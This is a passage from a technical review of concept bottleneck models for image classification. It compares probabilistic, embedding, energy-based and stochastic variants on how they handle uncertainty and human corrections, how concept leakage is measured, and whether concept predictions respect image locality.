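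This volume only roughly measures uncertainty about the concept. It counts spread in every direction equally, but spread along the line between the two anchors changes the concept probability much more than spread at right angles to it. The method also deals mainly with data uncertainty. The network's weights are fixed after training, so the model doesn't represent uncertainty about whether they are right, and an unfamiliar bird could still get a small cloud in the wrong place. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) aims to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

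Kim and colleagues train the two parts in sequence. The concept predictor learns first, from the usual concept loss plus a small penalty for distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). Without the penalty, the variances could shrink to zero. The class predictor then learns from the sampled vectors, but with probability 0.5 they replace a concept's vector with the anchor for its true value. Like RandInt, this prepares the class predictor for corrections. Accuracy hardly depended on the replacement probability except when it was 1, which is equivalent to independent training.

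### A correction removes the image's information

When a person corrects a concept in a ProbCBM, the anchor for the true value replaces the sampled vectors. The anchor is the same for every image, so the correction discards any other information about the image that the concept's embedding held. In a CEM, a correction instead selects a vector computed from the image.

After a person has corrected every concept, a ProbCBM gives the same class probabilities to all images with the same concept labels. On the CelebA face task, its accuracy therefore has the same upper limit as that of a scalar bottleneck given the six true labels.

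The loss of information does no harm when the concepts determine the label. On CUB, a ProbCBM's accuracy rose steadily to 100% as Kim and colleagues corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts, and it rose faster when they first corrected the groups with the most uncertain concepts. A fixed replacement may even help on images unlike the training data, which partly motivated a later variational version of the CEM.

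Corrections also reduced uncertainty about the class, but this follows from the design. An anchor has no variance, so each correction removes some of the spread in the class embedding, whether or not it makes the prediction more accurate.

### How accurate the model and its uncertainty are

Kim and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They kept the 45 AwA2 attributes that are visible in photographs and dropped others, such as "fast". All the models used ResNet-18, a smaller image network than the ResNet-34 used in the CEM experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

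| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, large images: scalar bottleneck | 95.6 | 70.8 |
| CUB, large images: CEM | 95.4 | 75.9 |
| CUB, large images: ProbCBM | 95.6 | 71.8 |
| CUB, small images: scalar bottleneck | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| CUB, small images: ProbCBM without variances | 95.0 | 67.7 |
| CUB, small images: ProbCBM | 94.9 | 68.0 |
| AwA2: scalar bottleneck | 97.5 | 87.7 |
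| AwA2: ProbCBM without variances | 97.5 | 88.0 |
| AwA2: ProbCBM | 97.5 | 88.0 |

The ProbCBM was about as accurate as the scalar bottleneck and four points less accurate than the CEM on CUB. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to joint training, which lets a CEM's embeddings hold other information useful for predicting the class. The variances made almost no difference to accuracy, so the case for a ProbCBM depends on whether its uncertainty is informative.

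The first test used synthetic images of up to four handwritten digits, where each concept is the presence of one digit. Covering the upper half of a digit made the model much more uncertain about that digit. The model was also very uncertain about the concept "1" in an image that contained neither a 0 nor a 1. Kim and colleagues count this as ambiguity, although a person would say that there is no 1.

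The researchers covered a 64-by-64-pixel square in the centre of each photograph and counted how often the model's uncertainty rose. It rose for a larger share of images with a ProbCBM than with a scalar bottleneck, a CEM, or a scalar bottleneck with Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units and comparing the predictions. The paper reports these results only in charts.

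This comparison changes both the model and the measure of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues used the covariance for the ProbCBM and the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the other models. Computing the entropy for the ProbCBM too would show how much the covariance adds. The test also measures only whether uncertainty rises, not by how much or for which concepts. A model would get a perfect score if its uncertainty about every concept rose slightly whenever part of an image was missing, even for concepts unrelated to that part. Tests of locality separately address whether concept predictions depend on the relevant parts of the image.

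Uncertainty grew when the researchers cut out larger patches or shifted the colours further. When they sorted the test images into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower concept and class accuracy. The covariance is therefore useful as a warning, but ordinary probabilities near 0.5 also tend to go with mistakes, so these results don't show that the covariance contains any information a user couldn't get from the probability.

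### Low uncertainty about things the image doesn't show

Kim and colleagues show a photograph of a deer with no visible horns or spots, where the model was highly uncertain about both. By contrast, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* reports that ProbCBMs often have low uncertainty about visually unclear concepts, and gives examples that it describes as limited in scope. Either paper's hand-picked pictures can't establish how often this failure occurs, but the training labels make it plausible. If every photograph of a species is labelled as having horns, even when the horns are hidden, training does little to make a model that recognises the species uncertain about them.

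The same paper proposes a different concept loss that puts less pressure on the model to go from fairly sure to certain. During training, the model draws a yes/no value from its own concept probability p and learns only if the draw disagrees with the label. For a concept labelled as present, the usual loss pushes the logit upwards with a strength of 1 − p. A disagreeing draw also has a probability of 1 − p, so the average push under the new loss is (1 − p)². When p is 0.9, the push falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but when p is 0.1, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The new loss therefore gives little protection against a wrong label when the model is confidently right.

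### People who are unsure

The experiments with CEMs so far assumed that a person says with certainty whether a concept is present. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) instead studies people who express doubt. It mainly uses CEMs, but also tests scalar bottlenecks that pass probabilities. It also trains models "with uncertainty", using concept labels that can be any probability between 0 and 1.

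A CEM can accept such an answer without any change to its design, because the correction sets a mixing proportion. In the earlier example of a white-winged bird in shadow, the active embedding was (2, 0), the inactive one (0, 1) and the label weights (1, −1). If a person is 70% sure that the wings are white, the mixture is

0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3),

and the species' score is 1.1. It was −0.7 before the correction and would be 2 after a certain one. RandInt and IntCEM training correct concepts only to 0 or 1, however, so they don't prepare a model for a person's intermediate answers. The correction procedure of a ProbCBM likewise offers only two anchors.

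A person's uncertain answer, like a single concept probability, doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. A person may answer 0.5 because the belly is hidden or because they can't tell red from rufous. An honest uncertain answer can also lower accuracy on a dataset such as CUB. If a model has correctly inferred a white belly from the species and given it a probability of 0.95, a person who can't see the belly and answers 0.5 removes that evidence.

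### Energy-based models and related concepts

In both CEMs and ProbCBMs, correcting one concept does not change the predictions for the others. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model (ECBM) in which correcting "yellow breast" can also change the prediction for "yellow belly". The ECBM assigns each combination of image, concepts and label a single number, called its energy, which is lower when the parts fit together better.

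The total energy is a weighted sum of the energies from three networks. The first measures how well the image fits a class, the second how well it fits each concept value, and the third, the global network, how well all the concept values fit the class and each other. The first two can produce probabilities on their own. If "yellow belly" has an energy of 1 when present and 3 when absent, the probability that it is present is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88.

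Like a CEM, an ECBM gives each concept a positive and a negative embedding and mixes them in proportion to the concept probability. But the ECBM learns one pair per concept for the whole dataset instead of computing the pair from each image. In that respect, its embeddings are closer to the anchors of a ProbCBM.

An ECBM predicts the concepts and the label together, rather than in one pass from image to concepts to label. It starts with provisional values and adjusts them all by gradient descent until the total energy is as low as possible. It then rounds each concept to yes or no and picks a class. When a person corrects a concept, the model keeps that value fixed and adjusts the rest.

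This example uses invented energies and a fixed species to show how a correction spreads. The image network gives "yellow breast" an energy of 2.5 if present and 0.5 if absent, and "yellow belly" an energy of 2 if present and 1 if absent. The global network adds 2 if only one of the two is present.

| Breast | Belly | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| not yellow | not yellow | 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5 |
| not yellow | yellow | 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5 |
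| yellow | not yellow | 2.5 + 1 + 2 = 5.5 |
| yellow | yellow | 2.5 + 2 + 0 = 4.5 |

At first the model predicts that neither the breast nor the belly is yellow. If a person corrects the breast to yellow, only the last two rows remain, and the lower of them has a yellow belly too.

Xu and colleagues compared the ECBM with other models on CUB, AwA2 and the CelebA face task, using the larger network ResNet-101 and five runs per model. "All concepts" is the percentage of images for which the model predicted every concept correctly.

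| Model | CUB, class | CUB, all concepts | CelebA, class | CelebA, all concepts | AwA2, class | AwA2, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar bottleneck | 75.9 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 38.1 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| CEM | 79.6 | 39.6 | 33.0 | 45.7 | 90.8 | 79.6 |
| ECBM | 81.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 47.8 | 91.2 | 85.4 |

The paper also reports results for a ProbCBM, but it copies the CUB and AwA2 figures from Kim and colleagues, who used the much smaller ResNet-18. Only the CelebA result is a fair comparison, and on that dataset the ProbCBM reached 29.9%, between the scalar bottleneck and the CEM.

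The ECBM's class accuracy is only slightly better than the CEM's, but its lead in predicting all the CUB concepts is much larger. Xu and colleagues credit this to the links between concepts, but CUB also allows a shortcut. Each species has one fixed set of values for the 112 concepts, so a model that identifies the species directly from the image, as the ECBM's class network does, can use the species to fill in the concepts. The CelebA results fit this explanation. A face's class also determines its concepts, but the models rarely get the class right, and the ECBM's lead over the CEM there is only 2.1 points. When a model uses the shortcut, its concepts partly follow from the predicted label, so a wrong species can lead to a convincing but wrong set of concepts.

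An ECBM can also estimate conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a bird with a black bill has a black crown. For the first 20 CUB concepts, its estimates of how often one concept accompanies another differed from the true frequencies by 0.0017 on average. Within a single species, where CUB's labels never vary, the errors were below 0.01.

The ECBM predicted the remaining concepts better than the scalar bottleneck and the CEM did, however many concepts the researchers had corrected, but its class accuracy after corrections was lower than theirs. Xu and colleagues explain that the other models have strict bottlenecks, so a few correct concepts can change the label considerably. In an ECBM, the class network connects the image to the label without passing through the concepts, and corrections leave its energies unchanged. Hybrid bottlenecks have the same weakness.

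*EQ-CBM* (2024) combines a probabilistic bottleneck with energy-based models and reports better concept and task accuracy than earlier models on benchmark datasets.

### Correlated scalars instead of vectors

The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) passes a correction on to related concepts without any concept vectors. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) kept one logit per concept and modelled them jointly as a multivariate normal distribution. The network predicts a mean for each logit and a full covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together. In a ProbCBM, by contrast, each concept has a separate distribution, so one concept contains no information about another.

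A standard formula gives the effect of a correction. If the logit of a corrected concept moves from its mean μ₁ to a new value η₁, the mean of a related logit changes from μ₂ to

μ₂ + (covariance of the two ÷ variance of the first) × (η₁ − μ₁).

As an invented example, suppose the logits for "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If a person corrects the breast to yellow, raising its logit by 1.96, the belly's mean logit rises by 0.8 × 1.96 = 1.57, to 1.07. The probability of a yellow belly, computed at the mean logit, rises from 0.38 to 0.74. The variance of the belly's logit falls from 1 to 0.36, so the estimate is less uncertain.

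Koh and colleagues set corrected logits to percentile values, which can be less extreme than the model's own prediction. The correction would then move the logit in the wrong direction, along with every concept positively correlated with it. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit towards the true value as far as the edge of a confidence region, the range of values that the predicted distribution makes plausible. For a single concept and a 95% region, this is a move of 1.96 standard deviations, as in the example.

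To prevent leakage, Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the label predictor only yes/no values, which are sampled for uncorrected concepts and fixed for corrected ones. They report that corrections were significantly more effective in SCBMs than in related models on synthetic tables, CUB and the image dataset CIFAR-10. The synthetic data suit the method particularly well because the researchers generated the concepts from correlated normal logits, which is how an SCBM models them.

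Vandenhirtz and colleagues also expected ProbCBMs to respond to corrections the same way as CEMs, because neither model captures how concepts depend on each other. They did not account for what each model substitutes for a corrected concept, which matters whenever the concept set is incomplete.

| Model | A corrected concept becomes | Do other concepts change? | With every concept corrected, can the image still affect the label? |
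|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | a vector computed from the image | no | yes, through the concept vectors |
| ProbCBM | a fixed anchor | no | no |
| ECBM | a fixed vector | yes | yes, through the class network |
| SCBM | 0 or 1 | yes | no |

Learned correlations between concepts let a person get the same concepts right with fewer corrections, but they can't add information that the labelled concepts lack. When the labelled set is incomplete, an SCBM may therefore improve faster than a CEM over the first few corrections and still end up less accurate.

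### Using uncertainty to repair concepts

ProbCBMs report each concept's uncertainty to the user, but don't use it to determine how much they rely on that concept. In *ReCBM* (2026), Sui, Li and colleagues introduced a model of the same name that does. It uses reliable concepts to repair unreliable ones before predicting the label.

For each concept, the network predicts a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5, so a single probability can't distinguish them, but the first is narrow, as if the model had strong evidence on both sides, and the second is flat, as if it had no evidence. However, Sui and colleagues also train the network to give high uncertainty when its concept prediction is wrong and low uncertainty when it is right. In practice, the uncertainty is therefore an estimate of the risk of error, whether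 the cause is a belly hidden in the image or an untrained network.

Three tables of learned weights record which concepts tend to share the same value, which imply others, and which exclude each other. Suppose the related concepts, weighted by reliability, provide evidence of 1.2 for a yellow belly and 0.3 against it (invented numbers). The model then repairs the concept as follows.

1. The proposed probability is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8.
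2. The total evidence of 1.5 determines how much the proposal counts, which is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6.
3. A "receiver gate" controls how readily the concept accepts changes. It is higher if the concept is uncertain or disagrees with a well-supported proposal. Here it is 0.9.
4. With a step size of 1, a current probability of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.52.

The model repeats this five or ten times, depending on the dataset. A "source gate" limits the influence of concepts that are uncertain or inconsistent with their neighbours, and a final step preserves confident predictions that have little related evidence.

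Sui and colleagues tested it on CUB, on images of white blood cells with 24 concepts, and on synthetic data. They corrupted an increasing share of the concept predictions, either setting them to 0.5 ("missing") or reversing them ("flipped"). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three datasets and all corruption levels from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Concepts, missing | Labels, missing | Concepts, flipped | Labels, flipped |
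|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCBM | 86.6 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 57.6 |
| ProbCBM | 64.7 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 30.1 |
| SCBM | 61.1 | 38.5 | 56.4 | 36.1 |
| Scalar, joint | 58.6 | 70.5 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Scalar, independent | 64.5 | 66.5 | 50.1 | 28.7 |

ReCBM's largest gains are on flipped concepts, but the test favours it. Every flipped concept was also given the maximum uncertainty, so ReCBM had a reliable signal of which values were wrong, which a plain scalar bottleneck cannot use. ReCBM had also been trained on concepts flipped and marked in the same way. With missing concepts, it beat the joint scalar model by only 3.2 points in label accuracy.

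With half of the concepts flipped on the blood cells, the gates raised ReCBM's label accuracy from 14.7% to 76.0%. Compared with no exchange, exchanging evidence without the gates still repaired many concepts, raising the share that were correct from 49.9% to 74.8%, but it raised label accuracy only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

ReCBM also allows a new kind of intervention, in which a person marks a concept as unreliable without giving its true value. Sui and colleagues flipped half of the concept predictions, then marked a growing share of the flipped ones as unreliable without correcting them. As they marked more, concept and label accuracy rose on all three datasets. This intervention is useful for the bird photographed from behind, where a person can see that the model has no basis for its answer about the belly but can't supply a better one.

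Sui and colleagues did not compare ReCBM with CEMs or ECBMs. Because ReCBM's label predictor receives one probability per concept, its repairs can recover only what the other named concepts imply. A CEM's vectors can hold information that no named concept contains, but a CEM has no comparable way to mark a vector as unreliable.

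## What else the embeddings encode, and whether the predictions can be read (2023–2026)

A CEM can be accurate on an incomplete concept set because its vectors contain more information than the concept labels. Many researchers see this as a threat to interpretability. If the vector for "has white wings" also contains evidence about the species, a person who reads a probability of 0.95 for white wings sees only part of what the label predictor uses.

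*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in its representation of the grade. If a clinician then corrected the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

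A separate objection concerns the label predictor. None of its sixteen weights per concept shows how much white wings count towards a species.

### Leakage about the task and about other concepts

Mutual information makes the complaint about extra information precise. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ its learned representation and Y the task label. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, the representation contains more information about the task label than the concept's true label does:

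I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In interconcept leakage, it contains more information about some other concept j than the true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where j ≠ i.

The concepts i and j must differ. If j equaled i, the right-hand side would be the total uncertainty about the concept's label, and no representation can contain more information about a label than that.

Only the excess counts, because even a perfect yes/no value for white wings contains some information about whether the belly is white.

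For example, in the toy task of Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities are positive. Each true concept alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy, so it provides 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. If a learned concept probability alone predicted the label with 95% accuracy, with errors equally common in both directions, it would provide 0.71 bits, and the extra 0.52 bits would be task leakage.

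*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* turns this difference into a concepts-task leakage score:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the task label. In the toy example H(Y) is 1 bit, so the score is 0.52. If the difference is negative, the score is zero, because a representation that is less informative than the true label is a sign of poor concept learning, not of leakage.

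The paper's interconcept leakage score compares two learned concepts with each other instead of comparing one with the other's label:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The paper says that dividing by the entropies keeps this score between 0 and 1. That is true for yes/no values, but the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so for probabilities and logits the score depends on how it is estimated. The researchers estimated all these quantities from the distances between neighbouring examples.

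### Impurity scores and their problems

An older measure of leakage, the oracle impurity score, uses small networks trained to detect it. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* introduced the score in 2023, and computing it takes three steps.

1. For every pair of concepts, train a small network to predict the true value of concept j from the learned representation of concept i, and record its AUC.
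2. Do the same with the true label of concept i in place of the representation.
3. Subtract the second table of AUCs from the first, square the differences, add them up, take the square root and multiply by 2/k, where k is the number of concepts.

Suppose a model has two independent concepts, so the true label of one predicts the other only at chance, with an AUC of 0.5. If each learned representation predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.9, each difference is 0.4 and the score is √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.57.

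The same work's niche impurity score extends the idea to groups of representations.

Hard bottlenecks can test these scores because they have no leakage by definition. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that the CTL and ICL scores stayed close to zero for hard bottlenecks on every dataset, but neither impurity score did. The squaring in step 3 may be part of the reason. If a hard model sometimes gets a concept wrong, its predictions for that concept predict related concepts less well than the true labels do, and the oracle impurity score counts that difference as impurity too. The score also varied widely when the researchers recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks.

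The researchers then checked which scores correlate with failed corrections. For many scalar bottlenecks, they corrected every concept and measured how far the accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained separately on the true concepts. The table gives each score's correlation with this shortfall on four of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
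| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Computer-generated 3D scenes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Computer-generated flat shapes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Leakage can be present without showing up in ordinary accuracy figures at all. On the 3D scenes, two scalar models with different concept-loss weights both predicted the concepts and the task perfectly. After all the concepts were corrected, one still matched the separately trained label predictor, but the other fell 67 percentage points below it. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were missing, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was too simple for the task.

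All this validation used scalar models. The researchers acknowledge that the shortfall after corrections is not a good measure for CEMs, because a CEM with a lot of leakage can respond very well to corrections.

### What the vectors of a CEM contain

The CTL and ICL scores can't be applied directly to a CEM. The error in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a yes/no label from the estimate for a sixteen-entry vector would mix leakage with estimation error. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* therefore drops the subtraction and compares CEMs with each other. It estimates by what fraction each mixed vector reduces uncertainty about the task label, the other concepts and its own concept.

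The first of these shares rose and fell with task accuracy across CEMs trained with different settings, while concept accuracy did not. The paper concludes that CEMs succeed largely because of task leakage, which agrees with the CelebA results.

In scalar models, a higher concept-loss weight generally reduces leakage, unless it is so high that training suffers. In CEMs, however, a higher weight and more frequent random corrections during training made each vector more informative about other concepts as well as its own. No setting made the vectors more informative about their own concepts without this side effect. Leakage fell in the concept probabilities that users see, but not in the vectors that determine the label.

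When a dataset's concepts are correlated, this increase isn't necessarily interconcept leakage, although the paper describes it as leakage by definition. Without the subtraction, a vector that represents white wings more accurately will also appear to contain more information about white bellies. When the concepts are independent, as in one version of the flat-shapes dataset, any information about another concept is excess, so this objection doesn't apply.

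The researchers also looked for a form of task leakage that training with corrections might produce. For every image and concept, a CEM computes one vector that matches the true concept value and one that doesn't. For a white-winged bird, the active embedding matches. If matching vectors are more informative about the task than the others, the paper calls the difference alignment leakage. Its score is

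(active, matching) − (active, not matching) + (inactive, matching) − (inactive, not matching),

where each term is the average share of task uncertainty that those vectors remove. Including both embeddings makes the comparison fair, because active and inactive embeddings are then both measured on images with the concept and on images without it.

Alignment leakage appeared on CUB and a small synthetic tabular dataset, but not on the skin lesions or either set of computer-generated images. It was stronger with a high concept-loss weight and frequent random corrections. RandInt is a plausible cause, because when it corrects a concept, the task loss trains only the matching vector. A correction at test time may therefore help partly by selecting the vector that contains more information about the answer. This makes a steep intervention curve weak evidence that a CEM bases its prediction on the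 concept itself.

Researchers disagree about which kind of leakage is harmful. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concept set is incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* considers task leakage the main problem, and notes that leakage between concepts can help a model recover from concept errors by giving it another way to get the same information. CEMs tolerate a few wrong corrections, which fits the second paper's view. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that accurate models need some leakage when concepts are missing.

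### Why concept labels do not create a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training loss. The concept loss rewards a representation for containing everything needed to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, the representation of "has white wings" could encode the entire photograph and still have a perfect concept loss. The argument applies to scalar models as well as CEMs, although a single number can hold less extra information.

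Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing penalty. For each concept, it minimises

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ),

the information that the representation Zⱼ contains about the image X once the true label Cⱼ is known. The penalty is zero if the label fully determines how the representation is distributed. For yes/no concepts, it amounts to a squared error that pulls the representation towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A weight γ sets the strength of this pull, and random noise added to the representation during training makes the penalty computable.

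These targets also simplify corrections, because a corrected concept is set to 3 or −3. Scalar models with logits need percentile values instead, which Almudévar and colleagues criticise as having no basis in probability theory.

To measure leakage, they left some known factors out of the concept set and tested whether the representations still contained them. One classifier predicted a missing factor from the true concepts alone, and another also received the representations. The score is how much the representations reduce uncertainty about the factor, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about it.

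The table gives this score and the task accuracy as percentages for three datasets. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, labelled by the object's shape, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. All the missing factors in the table are relevant to the task.

| Model | MPI3D, leakage | MPI3D, accuracy | CIFAR-10, leakage | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CUB, leakage | CUB, accuracy |
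|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Scalar bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal model, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal model, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D and CIFAR-10, the CEM's representations contained more information about the missing factors than those of a network with no concept labels. Almudévar and colleagues conclude that CEMs and energy-based models generally preserve the most such information. The evidence on CEMs is mixed. The CEM was level with the scalar model on CUB and slightly below it on the other two datasets. It scored 15.8% against 18.1% on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated 3D scenes, and 1.1% against 1.4% on the animal photographs of AwA2. These differences are within the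 variation between runs.

The contrast was clearer for factors that don't affect the label, such as the vertical position of the robot arm. The CEM's score was about twice the scalar model's on both datasets where the researchers could test this (15.5% against 7.4%, and 40.9% against 20.6%). So a CEM's vectors also keep information that the task doesn't require. The minimal models removed all of it, even with a low γ.

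On MPI3D, enforcing a real bottleneck with a high γ removed the information missing from the named concepts, and accuracy fell from about 100% to 24.9%. A stochastic bottleneck, which passes only yes/no values to its label predictor, reached almost the same accuracy, 24.2%, so this is probably close to the highest accuracy the named concepts allow. On CUB, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about four points, and the weak one did not lower it.

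Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against their model, because it shows that the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. That is reasonable for a user who needs every prediction to follow from the named concepts, but the model loses three-quarters of the correct answers on MPI3D, which matters to a user who needs the right answer. The same penalty would also defeat the purpose of a CEM, because if the concept's label determined the vector, its sixteen numbers would contain no more information than a single number.

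### A penalty on information about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (February 2026) proposes a penalty that works with many existing designs, including IntCEMs. Its objective rewards concept representations that are informative about the label and that follow from the network's internal features. It subtracts the penalty β × I(X; Ĉ), where I(X; Ĉ) is the information the representations contain about the image. One version of the method estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly, and another replaces it with entropies that are easier to calculate.

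This is a blunter penalty than the one in the minimal model. When the representations depend only on the image,

I(X; Ĉ) = I(C; Ĉ) + I(X; Ĉ | C).

The first part is information about the true concepts, which the model should keep, and the second is everything else. The 2026 penalty applies to both parts and relies on the other loss terms to preserve the concept information, while Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second part, one concept at a time.

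The table shows results on CUB for the version that estimates the information directly. Accuracy is in per cent, and a lower impurity score is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Oracle impurity | Oracle impurity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck, independent | 64.4 | 69.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Soft bottleneck, joint | 70.8 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 | 73.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
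| IntCEM | 75.9 | 77.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The IntCEM was the most accurate and the least pure model in this table. Even with the penalty, its impurity score was higher than the other three models' scores without the penalty. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predict the species, the IntCEM's impurity score rose to 20.9, or 18.0 with the penalty. They didn't test an ordinary CEM, so these results can't separate the effect of the vectors from that of intervention-aware training.

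This penalty seems to improve both accuracy and purity, unlike the minimal model's. The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that accuracy is uniformly higher. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, but on AwA2 several models became slightly worse, including the hard independent one, which fell from 83.6% to 83.4%.

It is also unclear whether the penalty works by removing information. The researchers tracked the information in the representations during training and found that, in some cases, representations trained without the penalty contained less information about the image than those trained with it. They suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard too much, including useful features. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive. The impurity score also has the faults already described, which may explain why the hard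 bottleneck scored 3.8 despite having no leakage to remove.

### Do concept predictions use the right part of the image?

A concept prediction can also rely on the wrong part of the image, which leakage scores don't detect. For example, a model that predicts the colour of a bird's tail from the bird's head would have no leakage if it passed only a yes/no value to the label predictor.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels needed to predict it. They tested in several ways whether models respect locality, meaning that changes outside this region do not affect the concept's prediction.

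In the harshest test, an algorithm alters the pixels outside the region to change the concept probability as much as possible. The researchers used simple synthetic images with a triangle or a square at each location. The shapes were independent, so a model had no reason to use one location to identify the shape at another. The algorithm could change the probabilities by an average of 1.00 (the largest possible change) for the scalar model, 0.72 for a CEM and 0.64 for a ProbCBM, although all three models classified every unaltered image correctly.

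Such altered images may not resemble anything a model would meet in practice. A milder test covers part of the image with a plain patch and measures the average change in a concept's probability. The probability should change a lot when the patch covers the relevant part, and hardly at all when it covers a part that belongs to an unrelated concept. The researchers also ran this test on COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes in which each concept is the presence of an object, such as a bowl.

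| Images and model | Change when the relevant part is covered | Change when an irrelevant part is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, scalar | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic, ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, scalar | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, scalar | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

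Raman and colleagues suggest that CEMs and ProbCBMs can reduce the problem because they represent each concept in more detail, but the masking results give little support to this for CEMs. On the synthetic images, masking an irrelevant region changed the CEM's predictions almost as much as masking a relevant one, whereas the scalar model distinguished the two well. On the photographs, the CEM's predictions were more stable, but they were equally stable when the mask covered the thing the concept describes. Only the ProbCBM on COCO had predictions that changed less when irrelevant regions were masked but still changed clearly more when relevant ones were.

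No model passed on CUB. In one example, covering a bird's tail didn't change the predicted tail colour. CUB's labels encourage this because they are the same for every bird of a species, so a model that recognises the species from the head can predict the tail colour without seeing the tail.

Correlated concepts create the same temptation in other datasets, and Raman and colleagues give a bound for it. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and s of them can each give a clue about an unknown concept. Each clue is available with probability at least β and is wrong with probability at most α. Then some predictor can infer the unknown concept from the others with an error of at most

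α + (1 − β)ˢ,

provided the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each available 30% of the time and wrong 2% of the time, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. High concept accuracy is therefore compatible with never looking at the feature in question.

When the researchers trained on more of the possible combinations of concepts, the predictions varied less between images that shared a concept's value but differed in other ways. Early stopping, penalties on large weights and training on altered images were less useful, because they could not greatly reduce the effect of the harshest test without lowering accuracy.

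### Making the final prediction readable

Even if every vector contained only its own concept, the label predictor of a CEM would be hard to read. In a scalar bottleneck with a linear label predictor, a single weight shows how much a concept counts for a species in every image. In a CEM, the concept's contribution is a weighted sum of its vector's entries, which change from image to image. In the earlier example, the same corrected concept contributed 2 to the species' score for one photograph and 0.5 for the other. A reader can list these contributions for one photograph, but can't tell from the weights how much white wings matter in general.

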